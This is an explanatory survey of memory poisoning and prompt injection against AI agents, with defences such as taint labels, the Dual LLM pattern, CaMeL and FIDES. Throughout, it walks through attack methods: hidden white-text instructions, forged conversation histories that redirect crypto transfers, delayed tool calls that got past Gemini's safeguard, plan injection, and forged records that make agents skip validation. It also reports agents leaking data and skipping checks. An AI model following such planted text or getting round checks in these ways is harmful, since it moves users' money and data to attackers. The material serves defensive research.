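# Memory isolation and verifiable context in AI agents built on language models

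## What is an agent's memory, and what does it mean to isolate or verify it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. It receives a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or an email program, reads the result and continues until the task is done. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes outside the model that the software adds to the model's input in later sessions. Memory spares users from repeating themselves, but it also makes agents vulnerable to memory poisoning, in which an attacker's text ends up in a note and can influence what the agent does a month later. This is possible because strangers write much of what an agent reads.

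Two kinds of design try to prevent it. Memory isolation keeps untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written, out of the context or store that steers the agent's decisions. Verifiable context attaches evidence to stored text, so ordinary code can check who wrote an entry, where it came from and whether anyone has altered it.

Suppose Nora, who owns a bookshop, has an AI assistant that reads her email, browses the web and pays her bills. In March she asks it to find the cheapest courier and remember the answer. The assistant opens a comparison page that anyone can edit. Someone has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to record that Harrow Parcels now takes payments at an account ending in 4471. The assistant saves a note: "Cheapest courier: Harrow Parcels. Payments to account ending 4471." In April a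 genuine invoice arrives from Harrow, Nora types "pay the courier", and the assistant sends the money to whoever edited the page. By then the page may be gone, and nothing distinguishes the note from the assistant's other notes.

### The loop and the store

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop. A program sends the model a list of messages and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the whole list again. Each message has a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person's request, "assistant" for the model's earlier output and "tool" for tool results. The model only outputs text that the program recognises as a request,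 so the program can refuse to carry out an action such as paying a bill. Costa and colleagues put their security check at this point, before the program runs the tool.

The program resends everything because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with every request. A newer beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The guide also notes that earlier "assistant" messages can be synthetic, written by the developer rather than by Claude. The model has no memory of its own to check the transcript against, so if someone edits the history between two calls, the model works from the edited version.

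All the text that the model receives at one step is its context. A context lasts as long as the session, whereas persistent memory outlives it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe memory with three operations. Formation, F, turns what happened at a step (tool results, reasoning, feedback, together written φ) into candidate entries. Evolution, E, merges the candidates into the store M, where it may remove duplicates or resolve conflicts. Retrieval, R, picks out what seems relevant to the current observation o and task Q. In symbols:

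- M(t+1) = E(F(M(t), φ(t)))
- m(t) = R(M(t), o(t), Q)
- a(t) = π(o(t), m(t), Q)

Here m is the recalled text, a is the agent's next action and π is the model's way of choosing it. These formulas do not include the origin of φ. Nora's own words and the white text on the comparison page enter F in the same way, and the m that reaches π does not record the difference. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, observe that in practice, too, agents retrieve long-term entries without verifying where they came from.

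Hu and colleagues treat short-term and long-term memory as two uses of a single container. That is reasonable for a general theory, but for security, the movement of content between the two matters a great deal. An injected sentence that stays in the context can do harm for one session, but once it is copied into the long-term store, it can do harm in later sessions without any further action by the attacker.

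### Four ways to store a memory

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, a test of memory attacks, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built the same simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory.

The simplest form of memory is a sliding window. The program keeps the whole history in the context, with no separate store, until space runs out, and then drops the oldest text. Nora's assistant would keep the comparison page itself, including the white text, until enough later conversation pushed it out.

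When memory is an explicit list, the model calls a tool to add an item when the user says something like "remember", and the program puts the entire list into the system message at every turn. People can read the list and delete items. Anthropic's *Memory tool* works similarly, letting the model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions.

With retrieval, the program cuts past conversations into chunks, 512 characters long in this test, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When Nora mentions couriers, the program finds the eight chunks closest in meaning to her message and places them before it. Retrieval scales to long histories, but a user has no practical way to look through the index.

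The fourth assistant used Mem0, an open-source framework in which a second model extracts short facts from each turn and reconciles them with those already stored. Mem0 then adds the ten most relevant facts to the context. If Nora's store already held Harrow's real account number, the second model might well treat the new number as a correction and discard the old one.

How an agent stores its memory affects what anyone can verify later. A window or a chunk preserves the original wording, so software can compare it with the source. An extracted fact is new text written by a model, so it doesn't match the source word for word.

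They also share a weakness, which Das and colleagues point out. A recalled memory returns as part of the system prompt, which developers train models to trust highly, rather than as a tool result. The stranger's line, which entered in March through the least trusted channel, therefore came back in April through the most trusted one. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of memory in current products, sensibly recommends that neither a web page nor a note about it should gain the authority of an approved instruction merely because it has stayed in memory.

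### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

The white text on the courier page is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in untrusted content that the agent follows as if its user had given it. SQL injection is a similar attack on older software, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database cannot execute the input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and that process has no separate categories for instructions and data.

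The program flattens the message roles into one text before the model runs, so only tags in that text separate them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that sources with different levels of trust arrive as one token sequence and pass through the same layers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its tag contradicts this. Delimiters and written warnings help somewhat, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they create no hard security boundary.

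*ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model itself by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them, so that the same word is represented differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training. The separation is still a matter of degree, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Architectural defences don't depend on that forecast, because they are designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and they limit what happens then.

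### Altered, from where, and with what authority?

No one has altered Nora's note since the assistant saved it, but its content came from a page that anyone can edit, and it must not determine where her money goes. Alteration, origin and permitted use are three separate things to check, and a system that checks only for alteration would accept the note as sound.

Verification checks whether a text has been altered and where it came from. Its basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, compares this value to a fingerprint because it depends on the entire text and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same value. If the software hashes the note in March and again in April, the two hashes will differ if even one digit of the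 account number has changed. But an intruder who can rewrite the note can also replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature solves this problem because computing it requires the signer's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature protects authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, so signing the note does not hide its contents.

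If Nora's assistant had signed its note in March, the signature would still be valid in April and would prove that the assistant wrote those words. Tracing the account number to a public page also requires a record of the entry's sources, called its provenance, and the signature has to cover that record too.

Isolation limits what untrusted text can influence. When an agent reads a web page, an isolated design keeps the page's text out of the step where the agent chooses whom to pay. In the Dual LLM pattern, for instance, a second model without tools reads the page. Isolation doesn't protect against someone who breaks into the database and edits a trusted entry. It also depends on knowing where an entry came from to decide whether to treat it as trusted, so many practical systems need some verification as well as isolation.

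### Labels, noninterference and endorsement

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (who may read something) from integrity, which has two meanings. In cryptography, it means that the data have not changed. In information-flow control, the branch of security that tracks how data influence other data, it means that nobody untrusted could have shaped them. Nora's note has integrity in the cryptographic sense because it has not changed, but it lacks integrity in the second sense because someone untrusted could have shaped it.

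A taint label marks data that lacks integrity in this second sense, and the label carries over to everything that software derives from that data. In the simplest version, which Costa and colleagues use, each item is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and any combination that includes a U is U. A finer version lists everyone who may have written the item. If Ann and Ben may have written one document and Ben and Carl another, then a text that draws on both has three possible writers. Confidentiality labels list permitted readers instead, and combining two documents narrows the list to people who may read both. Because nobody can say precisely which words in a prompt influenced a model's output, Costa and colleagues give the output the combined label of everything the model received. The courier note would therefore be labelled U as soon as the assistant wrote it. A policy that allows payments only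 when they are based on trusted data would then block the April transfer, however the note was worded.

The classical standard for such a system working perfectly is noninterference. Let P(x, u) be the agent's protected actions when its trusted input is x and its untrusted input is u. The system satisfies noninterference for integrity if P(x, u) = P(x, u′) for every x, u and u′. For example, the assistant would make the same payments if any other page replaced the comparison page.

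Noninterference is far too strict here. Nora asked for the cheapest courier, so the page is meant to influence whom she pays. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, note that the requirements of realistic systems typically violate noninterference. Such systems need a controlled exception, which for integrity is called endorsement. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, define endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. For example, Nora might compare the account number with one on an old paper invoice and approve it for this payment. Her approval would cover only that number and that use, and the rest of the page would stay untrusted.

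Endorsement gives up the guarantee of noninterference, and careless endorsement weakens security much further. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a sealed-bid auction in which the auctioneer endorses whatever Bob submits. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" and win by the smallest margin. They propose endorsing a value only if its supplier could have read everything that went into it. With restrictions of this kind in place, Kanniwadi and Myers proved that a powerful attacker can achieve no more than a weak one who acts only at the points where the program relaxes its rules, so a reviewer can concentrate on those points. The proof covers programs in a small formal language that pass a type checker, not agents built on language models, but the lesson that exceptions should be few and explicit still applies to agent design.

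### Two numbers that need each other

Researchers usually score a defence on two measures. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. It is easy to score well on only one of them, since an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero and an undefended agent may have excellent utility.

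Das and colleagues measured both, with attacks that aimed to make the assistant email a user's private details to a stranger. These are some of their results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Assistant | Attack success | Utility, ordinary average | Utility, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no defence | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Retrieved chunks, no defence | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Retrieved chunks, no sending once the session has touched untrusted content | 0% | 71% | 0% |

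The two utility columns summarise the same seven types of task, one as an average and the other as a harmonic mean, which falls to zero if any one type fails completely. Under the strict rule, the agent failed completely at tasks such as reading an email and replying to it, so the harmonic mean is zero even though the average is 71%. Someone who only wants facts recalled would barely notice this failure, but Nora, who answers customers all day, would soon switch the rule off.

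Attack success rates need the same suspicion, because they depend on the attacker's effort as well as the defence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also stresses that an injection can be present in the input without succeeding. Das and colleagues refined each attack email automatically, with eight variants per round for up to 40 rounds, and then tried the best one on unseen cases. Fixed lists of old attacks give more flattering figures. Ye and colleagues point to models with near-perfect benchmark scores that human testers and adaptive attacks still defeated almost every time. Each rate in *Trojan Hippo Bench* comes from only 60 runs, so even if those runs were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The zero for the strict rule has firmer support because it follows from a block in the code, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet,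 provided that the taint labels are never lost.

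## How does corrupted memory change what an agent does?

The false account number got into Nora's notes because her assistant read a web page and saved what it found there. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, call this indirect memory injection, their term for tampering through something the agent reads. An attacker with write access to the file or database where the notes are stored, perhaps on her laptop or a cloud company's server, could instead have added the number without going through the agent. They call this direct memory injection.

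They treat both as forms of context manipulation, and write the agent's context at one moment as c = (p, d, k, h). Here p is the user's request, d is outside data such as a web page, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history. If δ is the attacker's text and ⊕ means insertion, then:

- an ordinary injection from a web page gives (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h)
- direct memory injection gives (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ)

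Indirect memory injection starts like an ordinary injection, and δ moves into h when the agent saves what happened.

The two routes call for different remedies. A signature check exposes direct tampering if the intruder doesn't have the signing key, but it would not catch the courier note, because Nora's own assistant wrote it. The indirect route calls for isolation, or at least a record of where the note came from. A compromised plugin is an intermediate case. It has permission to write to memory, so its entries look legitimate unless the system records which component wrote each one.

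Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, list several ways an attacker could tamper directly with an agent's memory, including through unprotected storage on the user's device, third-party cloud services and malicious browser extensions. They also point to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose publicly accessible database exposed chat histories and access keys.

### False history in a cryptocurrency agent

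ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed over $25 million in early 2025. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model, but the model still decides when to call the tool that sends money.

Patlan and colleagues began with a plain prompt injection. They replied to a bot on X with a request for a small payment, and the bot paid, first on a test network and then with real funds on the main Ethereum network. This attack failed when tags around outside text marked it as data.

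ElizaOS kept a single conversation history for all users and platforms. On Discord, the researchers sent a bot a message containing a made-up exchange, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered only the question, but ElizaOS stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked the bot to send some ether, it sent the ether to the attacker's address. The researchers also wrote a false entry directly into the database of a bot for the Cosmos blockchain, and that bot redirected a transfer too. Both transfers took place on test networks, and real money moved only in the plain prompt injection attack.

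The CrAIBench test compares prompt injection with planted memories more widely, using more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attack cases. Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but planted memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model tested. Warnings in the system prompt helped much less against planted memories than against prompt injection. Extra training worked better, cutting the attack success rate on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, from 85.1% to 1.7%. However, the trained model was tested only on single-step tasks, and its training had included examples of memory injection.

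### ChatGPT and Gemini

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the indirect route on two widely used assistants. His post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on his blog Embrace The Red, explains how untrusted content could plant lasting instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent the attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered, including in future chats. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) dates the disclosure to September 2024, the month OpenAI extended memory to free and most paying users.

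According to TechSpot, OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report as a "safety" issue rather than a security issue, and acted only after seeing a working demonstration. It then released a fix for the macOS app, which TechSpot calls partial.

The Gemini case became public in February 2025, according to OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). As a precaution, Gemini already generally avoided calling certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted data, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Rehberger got round this by hiding an instruction in a document. It told Gemini to call the memory tool after the user's next message, so that the call seemed to come from the user. Users could at least check a settings page to see what Gemini had stored.

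Techzine reports that after earlier attacks by Rehberger, Google limited Gemini's ability to display links, which an attacker can use to extract data. With no known way left to extract data, Google took no further steps against delayed tool calls. Focusing on data theft is understandable for a chatbot, but it would not protect Nora. Her assistant can pay bills, so a false memory can cost her money even if no data leaks.

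### Adding steps to a web agent's plan

The Princeton group's second study tested two open-source agents that operate a web browser. Browser-use has one controller, which chooses each step based on the user's goal and the record of the session so far. Agent-E has a planner that breaks the request into steps and a navigation agent that carries them out. The planner reviews the plan after each step.

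Agent-E starts every session afresh, so it has no old history to corrupt. It does have a plan, though, and Patlan and colleagues added that to the model of context as a fifth part, P:

- c = (p, d, k, h, P)
- plan injection gives (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ)

The researchers wrote their additions directly into the stored context and did not change the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt. They call this the weakest form of context manipulation, but write access to an agent's plan seems like a lot for an attacker to start with. Their figures measure the damage tampering does once it has happened, not how often an attacker could manage it.

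One study tried three strengths of injection. Suppose the user wants a recipe and the attacker wants the user's home address. A non-contextual injection adds a step that sends the address to an outside site. A task-aligned injection first ties that extra step to cooking. A context-chained injection has the agent find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is nearest, and then pass the address on, so that each step seems to follow from the one before.

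The main comparison used 45 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of jobs on real websites, with five tasks from each of nine domains. In this version, called WebVoyager-Privacy, the attacker always wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, both prompt injection and tampering with the context succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added two prompt defences: safety guidelines in the system prompt and tags marking web content as data. On Agent-E, these sharply reduced the success rate of prompt injection, even when the attacker's text appeared at every retrieval, but a single context-chained injection into the plan still succeeded in 46% of cases. On Browser-use, where the injection went into the controller's memory, it succeeded in 63% of cases.

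The defences were weak here because the tags mark content from web pages, but the planner receives the altered plan as its own earlier work.

Agent-E's planner seems to have helped somewhat, because it compares steps with the user's request. Task-aligned injections succeeded in 20.6% of cases on Agent-E and 31% on Browser-use. But with only 45 tasks, even the gap between 46% and 63% could be due to chance.

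A second benchmark varied the attacker's goal against Agent-E, with 15 examples of each kind of goal and five runs of each example. When the user asked for an opinion, such as which technology product has been most influential, task-aligned injections determined the answer 94.7% of the time. When the question had a factual answer, they succeeded only 18.7% of the time. Injected advertisements succeeded 78.7% of the time. A plausible explanation is that the agent knows or can find evidence against a false fact, but has little evidence against a planted preference. Much of what people ask assistants for, such as the best courier, a good hotel or a reliable plumber, is closer to opinion than to fact.

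Both agents used GPT-4o for their main decisions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for navigation. OpenAI released those models in 2024, so the percentages are results for older models.

### What newer models do with a poisoned memory

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems. Each run was a series of separate sessions with one task each. The attacker's text appeared in a single tool result in the first session, so it could affect later sessions only through memory. Some runs used plain attack texts, and others used texts that another model had refined for each memory system. In a further set of runs, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

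| Memory system | Plain text | Refined text | Memory already full of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column also mixes tasks from four domains, which lowers the rates by itself, but crowding lowered them further for every system because ordinary memories can take the poisoned one's place in the context. Memora's rate was only 5.3%, but the successes were spread across so many runs that the attack worked at least once in 45% of them, and one success may be enough for an attacker who wants a payment.

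The five systems differed more in what they recalled than in what they stored. Four of them stored some form of the plain attack text almost every time. The exception, Mem0, stored it 61% of the time, perhaps because it extracts short facts and drops the rest. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but the search returned only short facts that left it out.

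The poisoned instruction could also spread to new entries when an agent acted on it and saved a record of what it had done. With refined texts in A-MEM, the agent recalled only these later entries in 13% of the sessions where it recalled the poison. Deleting the original note would not have protected those sessions, so a clean-up needs a record of what each entry came from.

### Four ways for a text to become a memory

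Agents differ in when they write to memory as well as in how they store it. Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to remember something.
- A standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
- The software summarises a long session when it ends or when the context fills up.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

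Only the first channel needs text that looks like a command. For the second, an attacker can state a false fact in a document and leave the agent to decide that it is worth storing. For the third, repeating a claim makes it look important enough to keep in the summary. The fourth is perhaps the most troubling, because a stored procedure directly determines how the agent does later work, and an agent that refines its own procedures may build on the attacker's step.

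Dash and colleagues wrote 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack and ran them on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

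Hermes and OpenClaw used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw recalls memories only when the model calls a search tool. The contrast is clearest for false facts that contain no command, of which OpenClaw stored 8% and Hermes 65%. Detectors designed for prompt injection also struggle with such facts. The best of four, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or repetition but only 43% of those without. Some of these tests were simplified by giving the agent web pages, emails and Slack messages as labelled text rather than through a tool.

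Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, obtained higher figures for OpenClaw using other models and explicit requests to remember a rule. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running it on DeepSeek and Qwen models rather than Claude. A user asked the agent an ordinary question about a text, image or PDF that contained the attacker's rule. OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In later sessions with the rule in memory, OpenClaw leaked data in 55.5% of trials and Claude Code in 81.7%. For instance, when asked to create a calendar event, the agent also invited the attacker's account.

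One defense tested was a reminder before and after each user request, with instructions not to save rules from outside sources without confirmation and to ask before acting on stored rules that might disclose information. For calendar attacks hidden in PDFs, the rate at which Claude Code stored the malicious rule fell from 83% to 7%. For plain text, it fell only from 97% to 84%. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder had almost no effect, and both agents still leaked data in 97% of trials.

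### Memory that chooses the tools

A poisoned memory can also change how an agent does a task that it otherwise completes correctly. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in terms of control flow, meaning which tools an agent calls and in what order. In a memory control-flow attack, a stored entry acts as an instruction to always use a certain tool or to do one step before another. The order can matter as much as the tool, for example when an agent transfers money before the required audit.

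One study took 36 tools from each of two developer frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a safe and a risky version. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an empty or harmless memory, they never broke the safety rules. With a planted entry in memory, they chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials and broke the safe order in 52.8% to 69.4%. The effect carried over to new sessions. Even after being corrected in conversation, the agent returned to the risky tool whenever a later task retrieved the entry.

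The attacker achieved these near-perfect rates by talking to the agent directly, which is easier than hiding text in a web page. The system prompt also told the agent to put stored preferences above its default guidelines, but removing that instruction hardly changed the rate. The rate also stayed above 90% with 100 harmless entries in the store. Summarising text before saving it reduced the share of malicious entries that were stored to between 61% and 64%, but every one that was stored still worked.

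An assistant should follow stored preferences, but the agent can't tell whose preferences they are. Xu and colleagues tried keeping system rules and user preferences in separate stores and telling the model to prioritize the rules. This still relied on the model to obey that instruction. On LangChain, the attack rate fell to 8% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Claude, but only to 64% for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, Gemini still chose the risky tool every time.

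### Forged records of the agent's own work

Some agents store their past reasoning so that they don't have to repeat it. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FARMA that forges these records. The attacker writes directly to the store, which requires write permission, perhaps obtained through a compromised plugin or an insider. The forged entries state that a safety check has already taken place, rather than telling the agent to skip it, and further entries cite the earlier ones as established practice.

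The researchers planted three such records and ten that built on them, and ran 50 trials for each setting. An agent that imported patient records skipped validation in every trial, whether it ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded against a question-answering agent in 52% of trials and a shopping agent in 48%. Those two agents could also see search results or product listings. The patient-records agent faced a yes-or-no choice and had nothing to contradict the forged history. As with the factual questions put to Agent-E, competing evidence seems to have limited the attack.

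A defence called A-MemGuard looks for memories that disagree with the majority. It failed completely on the medical agent because the forgeries had become the majority. Karamchandani and colleagues propose their own defence, SENTINEL, which screens entries before they reach the memory store. It cut the attack success rate to 0% for the medical and shopping agents and 6% for question answering, and rejected none of 326 genuine records. But the researchers had drawn up its list of suspicious phrases by studying FARMA's templates. When they let the attacker reword the entries with knowledge of those patterns, SENTINEL gave no significant protection.

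SENTINEL also has a layer that checks where an entry came from, but the forgeries passed it from the start. The layer read the source from a field in the entry itself, where the attacker had listed the agent as the author.

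## How can an agent use untrusted content without reading it?

An isolated design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the next action. But the agent still has to use that text, because answering an email or looking up an address means processing words that a stranger may have written.

The usual solution is to split the agent into two models. The planner chooses the actions and never receives untrusted text, while the quarantined reader receives the text but has no tools. The planner can pass on a value the reader has found without reading it, by using a handle, which is a name that stands for the value.

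### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the split as a way to build a safer assistant from models that remain easy to fool. Willison is the software developer who gave prompt injection its name. The pattern has a third component, the controller, which is ordinary software that stores values, passes text to the reader and runs the tools. Suppose Nora asks for a summary of her latest email:

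1. The planner requests the email and names the result `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
2. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the reader the text, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
3. The planner requests the display of `$VAR2`, and the controller shows Nora the summary.

The planner has arranged all this without reading the email. If the email contains an instruction to forward Nora's invoices, the instruction reaches only the reader, which can't forward anything.

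Willison lets the planner see the reader's output in one case, when the reader only sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories and ordinary code verifies that its answer is one of them. The planner gets only a handle for any other output, including summaries of summaries, because an injected instruction can survive a rewrite.

Willison expected the obvious alternative, asking the user to approve every action, to fail because people soon learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. But Willison also called the Dual LLM pattern "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection.

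### The right plan with the wrong address

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the design. Willison (2025) retells their example, which would suit Nora's assistant, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

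Suppose the notes are in a shared file, and someone has added a line with a false address for Bob. The planner never reads that line and produces a sensible plan: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. The reader reads the line and returns the attacker's address as Bob's. The planner passes on the handle, and the document goes to the attacker, even though Nora wanted every step in the plan.

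This attack changes the agent's data flow (which values pass from one step to the next) but not its control flow (which tools it calls and in what order). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work while attackers plant instructions in what they read. The banking part pairs user tasks with attacks in 144 ways. In 97 of the pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance generally defeats it. In the other 47, the plan may already contain what the attacker needs, such as a payment whose recipient the attacker can change, so separating the two models does little to prevent the attack.

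### CaMeL's program and its tags

The DeepMind researchers presented their own system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL keeps the planner and the reader, but the planner writes the whole plan as a program before either model has received any untrusted text. For Nora's request, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes, type=Text)
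address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes, type=Email)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The language is a restricted form of Python. The team chose Python because language models already write it well, and left out constructs such as arbitrary while-loops. A custom interpreter runs the program, which means that CaMeL can apply its own rules at every step. The interpreter calls the tools, sends text to the reader and stores the results. The planner sees Nora's request but none of these values:

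| Step | What the reader sees | What the handle holds | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Nothing | The full notes, including the false line | The shared file |
| `name` | The notes and a question | "Autumn price list" | The shared file, through the reader |
| `address` | The notes and a question | The attacker's address | The shared file, through the reader |
| `document` | Nothing | The price list | Nora's files, selected by `name` |
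| `send_email` | Nothing | No new value | The interpreter checks `address` and `document` before sending |

The reader must answer in the type that the program specifies, so it can't return a paragraph of instructions as an email address. According to Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), the reader can tell the planner whether it has enough information to do its job, but not which information is missing. Describing what is missing would require free text, which could carry an injection.

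While the program runs, the interpreter keeps a data-flow graph, a record of which values were used to compute which others. The graph shows that `address` depends on `notes`. Each value also carries tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them: Sources records where the value came from, and Readers records who may read it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For email, the policy might require a trusted recipient. If Nora's settings list the address as a known contact, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask her, which gives her a chance to notice that the address isn't Bob's. The interpreter would also ask her about Bob's real address if he were a new contact, because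 the tags record where an address came from, not whether it is correct.

The Readers tag protects the document by listing who may read it. If the attacker leaves the address alone but changes the document's name to "Staff salaries", a policy can check whether the recipient is on that file's list. Bob isn't, so the interpreter doesn't send the file.

The split can also protect Nora's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the reader can be a small model on Nora's computer. The company that runs the larger planner would then see her requests but not her emails and files.

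CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the call that the policy governs. A long program can therefore run up the cost of many model calls before a policy stops it at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of its possible steps, and a model checker searches every path for a violation. One of their rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, it reports the path to the planner, which can repair the program. The check treats a loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

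### FIDES and the choice of what to hide

CaMeL's planner must set its plan before it has any information about the notes. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time and see each result after the software has removed the untrusted parts. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as part of the company's Agent Framework.

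In FIDES, each piece of a tool result can have its own label for integrity and confidentiality. The planner's context also has a label, which normally starts as trusted and public. When a result arrives, a function called HIDE compares each piece's label with the context's. The planner sees any piece that would leave the context's label unchanged. HIDE stores every other piece in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For the meeting notes, the planner might see the file's creation date next to the variable name `#find_notes_0.body`. Hiding every result would be just as safe, but the planner would lose harmless details that help it plan.

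The rest of Nora's request proceeds much as in CaMeL. The planner uses a tool called `query_llm` to put questions to the reader, and each answer goes into another variable. When the planner requests the email, the software replaces the handles with the real values and checks their labels before it makes the call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
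- A tool may send information through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the information.

The integrity rule would block Nora's email because the address came from the shared notes. A looser version requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allows an untrusted message. Under that version, the assistant could send a summary of a web page to an address that Nora typed herself.

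Hiding all untrusted content from the planner causes trouble when the next step depends on that content. If Nora asks the assistant to check her last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the planner should add an event only if the emails contain a request. FIDES uses constrained inspection here. The planner sends the reader a yes-or-no question, and the software restricts the reader's output to those two values. The planner inspects the answer. If it is yes, a second query extracts the date and the participants, which the planner passes to the calendar through a handle without reading them.

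The label on the answer records its type as well as its origin. Types form an order by how much information they can carry:

- yes or no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

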